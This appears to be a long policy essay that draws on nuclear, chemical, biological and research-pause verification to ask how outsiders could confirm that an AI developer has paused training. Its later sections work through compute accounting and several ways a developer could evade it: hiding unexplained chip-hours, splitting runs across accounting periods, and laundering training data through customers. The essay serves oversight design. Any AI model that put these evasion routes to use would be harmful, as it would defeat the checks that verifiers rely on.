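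The reason for the halt was also disputed. The agencies attributed it mainly to international scrutiny after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, thought the American invasion of neighboring Iraq might explain it better. The reason matters for predicting a restart, because a government that stopped out of fear of invasion might resume once the danger passed.

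Some Israeli analysts rejected the whole approach. *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2007) argued that Israel had to plan around Iran's capabilities because it could only guess at Iran's intentions. That is understandable for a country that might be the target, but as a general rule it treats a government that has stopped its weapons work much like one that hasn't, which weakens the incentive to stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) called the distinction between capabilities and intentions a basic principle of threat assessment.

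In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. These findings broadly support the American judgement, but they make the halt look less complete. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 also suggest that officials had planned to end the main programme in 2003 while continuing some of the research elsewhere.

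### Had Iran decided to build a bomb by 2026?

For years after 2007, US intelligence chiefs said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reversed the halt, or that they had seen no sign that he had. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran was keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons, and that the US did not know whether Iran would eventually decide to build them.

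In March 2025 a later director, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, as quoted in *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025). The agencies added that pressure on him to do so had probably grown, according to the Iran Times (2025). By June, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran was therefore much closer to a bomb than in 2007, but the American judgement about its decision had hardly changed. The agencies believed that a single person had to authorise the programme, which helped by giving them a well-defined question. The question may not be well defined at a company where a board, a chief executive and a research director can each delay a run.

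The US and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump claimed that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb (Time, 2026). Gabbard's written testimony also undercut Trump's claim. She wrote that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). She left this out when she spoke.

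In its March threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) said that before the war Iran was "intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. This is compatible with Gabbard's testimony, because a government can intend to rebuild without having started. Intending to rebuild is also much less than deciding to build a bomb.

An Israeli strike during the war then killed Khamenei, whose decision the agencies had been tracking, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. American officials knew little about the new leader's position, according to a March 2026 story carried by ArcaMax. By July the agencies believed he was more interested in a weapon than his father had been, but that Iran had not moved to restart enrichment or weapons development. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*,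 which summarises a *New York Times* report, adds that much of the information about his views dated from before the war. He had since gone into hiding and was communicating little.

Iran had also moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into a fortified underground site. It could have been preparing for a restart or protecting expensive equipment from the next air raid. Outsiders face the same ambiguity when an AI developer keeps the saved parameters of a stopped training run, since storing them costs little whether or not the developer plans to resume.

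American analysts may also have been producing fewer joint judgements on such questions. In November 2026, five current and former officials said none of the National Intelligence Council's recent assessments had covered the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *US intelligence sharing on Iran slows down*. A government spokesperson replied that the council's output was close to its historical level.

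### Iraq destroyed the weapons and the proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, along with many of the records. In March 1992 it admitted that it had destroyed weapons in secret. By then inspectors could only dig up fragments, question the people involved and try to match what they found with what Iraq had made or imported.

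Fragments can help inspectors count destroyed missiles or bombs, but they are much less useful for a liquid. Iraq said it had poured away its anthrax in 1991, and in early 2003 it proposed testing the soil to show how much. Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, doubted that such tests could establish the quantity. If a government made more than it declared and poured away only the declared amount, the soil might look much the same as if it had made only that amount.

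Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and truthfully told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of the weapons. But he had spent years helping to deceive those inspectors, and his defection prompted Iraq to hand over a huge cache of hidden documents, which proved that it had been lying about its biological weapons. His evidence made it clearer that Iraq had concealed things, but did not settle whether it was still doing so.

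In early 2003 the US government proposed a different test, arguing that inspectors should not have to hunt for weapons because a country that had really decided to disarm would show them everything. A White House paper used South Africa as one of its models and listed signs of such a decision, such as commitment from the top, national programmes to dismantle weapons, and full cooperation. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the question was whether Saddam had made a strategic decision to give up the weapons. Blix also contrasted Iraq with South Africa, telling the Security Council in January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament.

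Iraq did start to cooperate more. In February, five weeks before the invasion, it gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix considered the list useful because interviews might fill some of the gaps left by the missing records.

After the invasion, the US and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to search Iraq. Its findings, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, came out in September 2004. Investigators could visit any site, read captured files and question imprisoned officials, including Saddam Hussein. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and they found no credible sign that it had resumed production. Treverton recounts that a presidential commission later called US intelligence "dead wrong" in almost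 all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The team found no written plan, but Saddam's aides had inferred this from long experience of him and from occasional spoken remarks. Iraq had no stockpile, but it also had not made the strategic decision Powell was asking about. Someone applying the American test could therefore be right about Saddam's attitude and still be disastrously wrong about his weapons.

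A verifier who judged AI developers by their attitude could make the same mistake. An evasive company may have stopped training as promised but be hiding something else, such as a security failure or a commercial problem. According to Duelfer, Saddam had a similar reason to be evasive, since he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

### South Africa kept the production records

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He decided to end the programme. The plant that made the highly enriched uranium closed in February 1990, and technicians took the bombs apart over the following year and a half. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October, without mentioning that much of the uranium had come out of bombs.

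Inspectors started work in South Africa in November 1991, and by September 1992 they had found no evidence that the country's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. They had checked the material from a dismantled arsenal before South Africa admitted to having had one. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. The IAEA then added weapons specialists to its team and reported in September 1993 that it had found no sign that the programme was continuing.

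The hardest task was to show that South Africa had not kept a bomb's worth of uranium. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three of the IAEA officials involved, described the work in the agency's *Bulletin* in 1995. The inspectors had to reconstruct how much the enrichment plant could have produced over its lifetime. An enrichment plant splits its uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, and none of the uranium-235 disappears. In a simple case, that gives

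*P* = *F* × (*x*F − *x*W) ÷ (*x*P − *x*W),

where *P* is the weight of the product, *F* is the weight of uranium fed in, and the three *x* terms are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, waste and product.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and makes a product of 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.40 per cent, the plant made about 347 kg. If the waste contains 0.38 per cent, it made about 369 kg. An error of two hundredths of a percentage point in measuring the waste could thus hide 22 kg, not far short of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. (These are illustrative figures, not South Africa's.)

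The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance. To resolve it, they compared years of accounting and operating records with the remaining material. The records also covered periods when the plant made nothing, including a shutdown of almost two years after a chemical accident in 1979. The IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared stock.

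South Africa had destroyed most of its design documents before the disclosure, which might have looked like Iraq's behaviour. But it had kept the records that tracked the uranium in and out of each bomb, and the inspectors could compare these with the plant's logs and with the metal itself. They also interviewed former staff, visited the weapons buildings and watched workers fill in two shafts dug for nuclear tests. Forging all this consistently would have been very hard, particularly the logs, which operators had written for their own use years before anyone planned to show them to an inspector.

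Libya gave up its programme more abruptly. It announced the decision on 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the US and Britain, and two months after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. IAEA officials were in the country before the end of the year, and American aircraft started removing equipment and documents in January. Removing the centrifuges was more reassuring than a promise because it made a restart much harder. Tracing the programme's history and foreign suppliers took longer, and the IAEA didn't return Libya to routine inspections until September 2008. Even then Libya was hiding chemical shells, which the new government declared after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011.

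### What carries over to AI training

The time each answer took depended much more on the country's cooperation than on the verifier's technology:

| Case | Main evidence | Time to a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Iran halts weapons work, 2003 | Secret intelligence, apparently including officers' notes; later an IAEA inquiry | Four years for the US; 12 for the IAEA |
| Iraq destroys weapons, 1991 | Captured files, searches and interrogations after an invasion | 13 years |
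| South Africa ends its programme, 1990 | Production records, uranium measurements, interviews and site visits | Six months after disclosure; three and a half years after the decision |
| Libya gives up its programme, 2003 | Surrendered equipment and documents | Weeks or months for the main facts; nearly five years for the rest |

South Africa is the best example for a developer that wants outsiders to believe it has stopped training. The developer could preserve its job logs, chip bookings and saved copies of the model, and list the people who carried out the order to stop. Iraq's case shows that a developer that secretly deleted a dangerous model and its training records might never be able to prove it had done so, even with honest witnesses.

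Iran's case supports asking narrow questions. US agencies were more confident that a defined set of activities had stopped by a certain year than they were about what Iran wanted. For AI, a similarly narrow question is "Did reinforcement learning on this model stop between these dates?", while "Has the company decided to slow down?" is closer to the question Powell asked about Iraq.

The South African method doesn't transfer easily to AI training, which leaves no material to weigh. Uranium and waste remain after enrichment. In 2019 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had already emptied. Training leaves only heat, which soon dissipates, and data, which the developer can erase. A developer also can't surrender a model the way Libya surrendered its centrifuges, because it could keep a copy on a few storage drives.

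A verifier could still keep accounts of chip time:

unaccounted chip time = chips installed × days − time spent on verified work − verified idle time

Over a year, OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.74 million H100 equivalents would provide about 635 million chip-days. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 17 million, or 2.7 per cent, so accounts of chip use would need a smaller error than that to rule out one hidden run. This standard is less demanding than the one for a large plutonium plant, where a 1 per cent error could hide enough plutonium for ten bombs. But inspectors can reweigh plutonium a year later if they doubt a result, whereas a chip's activity has to be measured at the time.

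AI decisions can also take effect much faster than nuclear ones. A country that decides to enrich uranium needs a plant, which usually takes years to build, so notice at the time of the decision gives inspectors years to prepare. A developer that already has the chips can switch them from customers to training within hours. A rule like the modified code could still give long warning of a new data centre, but notice of a run on existing chips might arrive on the day training began.

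The IAEA could spend almost two years checking South Africa's uranium accounts because the material was still there when the inspectors arrived. An inspector who reached a data centre two years after a disputed pause might find that the developer had replaced the chips.

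## Chemical and biological weapons, nuclear test bans and research moratoria

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which have few ordinary uses. Chemical and biological inspectors have a harder job, because industry uses many of the same substances to make dyes, pesticides and medicines. The treaties that ban these weapons therefore define them partly by their intended use. Inspectors still have to work out that intent from things they can count, even though judging intent seems closer to judging a decision.

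### Banning a purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, allows chlorine at a waterworks but not in a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

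The rule also covers substances that are not on the treaty's lists. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by its Department for Energy Security & Net Zero in November 2026, says that Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018. The lists did not include Novichoks until 2020, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

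Member states declare their relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations on routine visits. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the strictest list, Schedule 1, as covering chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Possessing any of these is suspicious in itself, but inspectors have to compare quantities for most other chemicals.

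Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Suppose a factory buys 100 tonnes in a year, uses 85 in the dye it sells and has 5 left in its tanks. The missing 10 tonnes might be ordinary waste, or might have become part of about 13 tonnes of mustard gas. Inspectors can check the batch logs and delivery notes, take samples, and look for equipment that a dye factory wouldn't need, such as unusually powerful air filters.

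UN inspectors in Iraq made a very strong inference of this kind in 1995. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, and said it was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. The inspectors also could not find 17 tonnes of the medium. That July, weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. The inference worked because inspectors could compare the amount Iraq imported with the amount its hospitals needed.

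Inspectors can't do these calculations for stocks they don't know about. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but it kept some weapons and used them several times from 2014. Outsiders thought the OPCW had seen the programme eliminated by 2016, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has been far more open. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that it has handed over more than 100,000 documents, and that inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

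### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the chemical convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors might therefore not enter until five days after giving notice, but the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site well before then.

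No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The US has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the US and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In its November statement, Britain expressed concern about reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan but called on Sudan to complete its own investigation.

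The main deterrent to requesting an inspection is probably the risk of finding nothing. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site is making weapons, and an inspection would have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if the site were making them. A clean result should lower the government's suspicion only to 54 per cent, but the accused state would present it as proof of innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused can demand an inspection in return.

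Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention also gives members milder options than a challenge inspection. A member can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation, and can request a special session of all members if doubts remain after 60 days. No challenge inspection has yet taken place, and the longer that continues, the more hostile the first one will probably look.

Five days' warning would be far too much before a data centre inspection. A developer could stop a forbidden training run in minutes and switch the chips to serving customers before the inspectors arrived, whereas a chemist hiding nerve agent production has to clean pipes that may still hold traces.

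### How the Soviet biological programme grew

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its biological weapons work.

Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, which was set up in the early 1970s and posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The cover was good because vaccine makers also need fermenters and dangerous germs. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, says the country built the world's largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment over the 20 years from 1972. In *Biohazard*, he says it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. This is the clearest known case of a country accelerating a weapons programme undetected under a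 ban without inspections.

Outsiders had suspicions, and the best clue came from an accident. In spring 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the story reached Western newspapers, American analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, which they had not realised were important. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, says they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs of a visit by the defence minister.

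It still left room for argument. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the meat explanation plausible for years, until his own team went to the city in the 1990s and traced the deaths to spores carried on the wind from the compound. A leak from one laboratory also could not show how large the programme was. It could not even prove that the programme was illegal, because the convention allows defensive research.

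Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek followed in 1992 with more detail. Their evidence turned a suspicion about one laboratory into knowledge of a national programme, and British and American officials could then press Moscow with specifics. But Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and the public did not learn his name until 1994.

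Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people. If they acted independently, the secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of lasting only if each person's chance of telling the West was no more than about 0.002 per cent. Fear and closed borders explain some of their silence, but many employees also didn't know what they were part of. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik said that for a long time he was unaware that his work violated the treaty.

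Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions, so the defectors could say much more about the laboratories and weapons than about who had ordered the expansion and why.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but without verification, many people in the Soviet programme assumed that he was lying.

### Preparing to test during a moratorium

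A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a misused vaccine plant. In 1958 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. That summer their experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the governments could not agree on inspections (National Security Archive, 2003), so each had to rely on its own sensors and spies.

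American officials worried about secret nuclear tests. In July 1961 a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested since November 1958. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* describes suspicious activity that the panel thought fitted other technical work equally well. A note to a letter by the Pentagon official Harold Brown records that the head of the CIA agreed. When Panofsky briefed the National Security Council in August, he stressed that a party hiding its tests can always succeed with enough effort, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

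In July, Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting in the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet government announced the decision publicly at the end of August and began testing on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests over the next two months.

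US intelligence analysed the Soviet decision to test within a week of the first test, too late to give warning. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) dated the decision to "probably in late July" and said that "contingent" preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. If so, the preparations began before the decision. An American agent who saw them in the spring could have correctly reported that the Soviet Union was preparing to test, but not that it had decided to.

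The US was also moving towards testing again. Kennedy said at the August meeting that it should clearly resume fairly soon, though he had not ordered it. Afterwards he authorised laboratory tests with yields of up to one tonne of TNT. The limits of the moratorium were evidently unclear to both sides. An American envoy reported that Khrushchev, asked about chemical explosions, had said "it all depends on what you mean by testing".

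In his March 1962 address, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised never again to offer an uninspected moratorium. He also rejected staying ready to test throughout a new one, arguing that the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that he would demand inspections for test preparations as well as monitors for the tests.

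He did not get them. The negotiators narrowed the ban to tests that countries could detect from outside. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal.

### What test-ban monitoring adds today

Sensors have improved greatly since then. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and test the air for radioactive material. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the 1958 experts' threshold for underground tests. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, says it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the date of an alleged explosion of a few hundred tonnes. That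 is only weak evidence against the allegation, because such a test could have been too small to detect.

The network can also dispel false suspicions. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that Floyd's analysts identified two events in northern Iran in 2024 as earthquakes after rumours of secret tests. The treaty's on-site inspections might settle a case like that of June 2020, but they can't start until the treaty enters into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

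None of this equipment detects a decision to test. In late 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia's defence minister then recommended starting preparations at once on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian defence minister recommends preparations be made for return to nuclear testing* (2025). The head of that test site had already said his staff could start whenever they received the order, the Kyiv Post (2024) reported. Outsiders learned all this because officials chose to say it publicly. If a site is always ready, its readiness is weak evidence that anyone has decided to use it.

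### Three pauses in research

Biologists have paused their own work three times with no inspectors at all.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert genes from animal viruses. The letter was not legally binding. Other gene-splicing could continue, though the group urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria.

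Compliance with the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments depended on trust within a small field whose members knew one another's work, and no breach is publicly known. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the scientists it funded.

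Outsiders could be slow to learn that those later rules had been broken. In early 1977, a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. *Science* reported the breach that September, months after the team had switched to a permitted piece.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills them when it does. Two teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They exempted work on how well natural strains spread. The halt lasted just over a year because governments took longer than expected to decide on safety rules. The public had only the researchers' word that they had stopped. In January 2013, the researchers announced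 that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. The US had not yet done so.

The US government imposed the third pause in October 2014, when it stopped new federal funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Laboratories with private or foreign money could continue, and the pause exempted most tests of natural viruses. Agencies could also grant exceptions for urgent health or security needs, and NIH soon let several of the roughly 20 affected projects resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing risky proposals replaced it.

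Officials checked compliance mainly by reading grant proposals and progress reports. In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, continue some coronavirus work on condition that it stop and report if an altered virus showed more than ten times the growth of the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that the group had failed to report a relevant result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this. Officials who rely on reports from the researchers they oversee may not learn in time that a pause should have taken effect, even when the government is paying for the work.

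### What this means for a pause in AI training

The table separates what each rule restricted from what anyone checked.

| Case | What the rule restricted | What outsiders checked | How a breach or restart became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose | Activity: quantities, equipment and records, mostly at declared sites | In Syria, from attacks and later a new government |
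| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose | Nothing routinely | In the Soviet Union, from an accident and then defectors |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Activity | Result: explosions | A Soviet announcement, about two days before the first test |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Activity | Nothing formally; colleagues and journals might have noticed results | The scientists announced the end |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Activity, defined by its likely result | Nothing formally | The scientists announced the end |
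| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Activity, defined by its likely result | Activity: proposals and reports | The government announced the end |

Outsiders did not check purpose directly in any of these cases. That matters for AI because the exemptions in a training pause often depend on purpose. A developer might stop building a more capable model but continue safety research, and the same run could serve both. The chemical convention's test combines purpose and quantity. A verifier can hardly check a promise that a run is for safety research, but could notice if the run used a hundred times the compute that such research normally needs. Like Iraq with its growth medium, a developer that says its chips only served customers ought to have usage records and bills to match.

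Checking results works less well for AI than for bombs, because even a small nuclear test shakes the ground, while a developer can train a model and tell nobody. The H5N1 and funding pauses applied to experiments likely to have dangerous results, so scientists and officials had to predict what an altered virus would do. A pause on training "dangerous" models would require a similar prediction before each run, so a limit on compute would be easier to check.

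The scientists' pauses are encouraging, but they had the advantage that university biologists work largely for publication. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the results or reveal the violation by publishing them. An AI developer, however, can profit from a secretly trained model without publishing anything, for example by using it to speed up its own research. Governments also can't stop a self-financed company by withholding grants. The nearest equivalent to a funding agency may be the cloud company that owns the chips, though it earns money from the training.

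The test moratorium is the closest match to an AI pause and the least reassuring precedent. A developer could obey a ban on large runs while it gathered chips, prepared data and tested methods in small experiments, then restart when it chose. It would not have Kennedy's difficulty in keeping scientists on standby, because its staff would have plenty of permitted work. To get warning of a restart, a verifier would have to watch these preparations, but it would often find a developer preparing for a run that its leaders had not yet approved.

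## Rules that make a decision checkable

A government that obeyed the nuclear test moratorium could still prepare for a test, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had decided to carry one out. Most people who design rules for an AI pause try to avoid this problem by choosing a condition that an auditor can measure, such as the share of chips serving customers or the age of the models that researchers use. The auditor can then check whether the developer meets the condition without knowing what its leaders have decided.

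### Dividing up the chips

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, offers four rules for American companies:

| Rule | What an auditor would check | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| All compute serves outside customers | That no chip does training or internal research | The developer generates training data early and saves it; engineers keep making models cheaper to run |
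| At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Who the customers are; whether the safety results and code are public | A friendly customer produces training data and sends it back; safety research also improves capabilities |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model did which work | Some work is hard to classify as AI research |
| The company's activities stay below a set level of risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe a month | Outside assessors' estimates | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

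Requiring all compute to serve customers comes closest to a pause. The company keeps earning money, and the auditor needs to recognise only one permitted activity. The drawback is that the chips stay busy. In a comment under *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper on enforcement, a reader points out that a pause is harder to monitor if developers may keep running existing models.

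"Serving customers" also needs a careful definition. A developer could have an outside company use its model to produce and grade training data, then buy the data back, and the chips would still count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on anything saved from customers' use. An auditor would have to keep checking this after the pause, because stockpiled data becomes useful only when training resumes.

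The group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so it would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the 25 per cent set aside for safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for work that its competitors could use. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, for fear of revealing how those systems work. The group suggests starting at about 5 per cent and raising the share if the arrangement works.

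Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, a company could still use the remaining 5 per cent to make its models more capable. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that is about 87,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four and a half months. The rule would slow a large developer but not stop it. It would also loosen as the company bought more chips, because 5 per cent of a fleet three times as large is equal to 15 per cent of the original fleet. A limit on the number of chips used for research would not loosen as the fleet grew.

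The risk limit is the hardest of the four to check because it depends on assessors' forecasts. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Better model tests would help, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superhuman AI development.) The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk limit the best of its four options because it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. It admits that a hostile government could more easily abuse such a limit, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

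### Making the chip-hours add up

Compute allocation rules depend on compute accounting, in which the developer's declared jobs must explain nearly all the work its chips could have done. The hard part is deciding how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. The simplest method that Baker and colleagues describe is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations an hour × efficiency).

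Efficiency here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. The auditor assumes a high figure so that the developer can't hide other work by claiming that the declared work ran slowly. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50 per cent.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and its declared jobs explain 92 per cent of their time over 30 days. The chips were available for 72 million hours, so 5.76 million hours are unexplained. That is as if 8,000 chips had spent the whole month on something else. At 50 per cent efficiency and a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, they could have done

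8,000 × 30 × 86,400 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The unexplained hours account for about 2 per cent of the compute estimated for training Grok 4. At that rate, the developer would need about four years to hide a run of Grok 4's size. The hours are therefore too few for a frontier pretraining run, but a smaller run might still break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that limit training. One bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The compute in the unexplained hours would be ten times the strictest limit and a hundredth of the loosest.

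A fixed percentage is also a poor standard because it lets a larger company hide more. The next table shows how much of a month's chip time a developer would need to hide to complete a run of each size, at the same efficiency.

| Size of the hidden run | 100,000 chips | 1.74 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8% | 0.4% |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Impossible in a month | 22% |
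| 10²⁷ FLOP | Impossible in a month | 45% |

If 8 per cent of its operations went unexplained each month, a developer with OpenAI's estimated fleet could complete a run of Grok 4's size in under three months. An agreement would do better to limit the total number of unexplained operations across months than the percentage in each month. Otherwise a developer could train for a few hours, save the unfinished model and continue in the next accounting period.

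Small amounts of hidden compute matter most for further training of an existing model, such as RL. The agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of such training. The 8,000 chips in the example could reach that limit in about seven hours. If the developer already had a strong model, an auditor would have to account for nearly every chip to rule out a forbidden improvement.

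An 8 per cent gap could also be innocent. If the auditor assumed 50 per cent efficiency and the developer's engineers achieved 46, honest declarations would account for only 92 per cent of the chip time. The opposite error would let a developer cheat. If the auditor assumed 46 per cent and the engineers achieved 50, the developer could hide 8 per cent of its chip time and its declarations would still appear complete. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, which would at least make false alarms less common.

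Customer traffic may be harder to account for than training. A company that wants to answer customers quickly may have to use its chips less efficiently, and Baker and colleagues put chip efficiency across all kinds of AI work at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. Under a rule that devotes 70 per cent or more of compute to customers, much of the accounting would involve this variable work.

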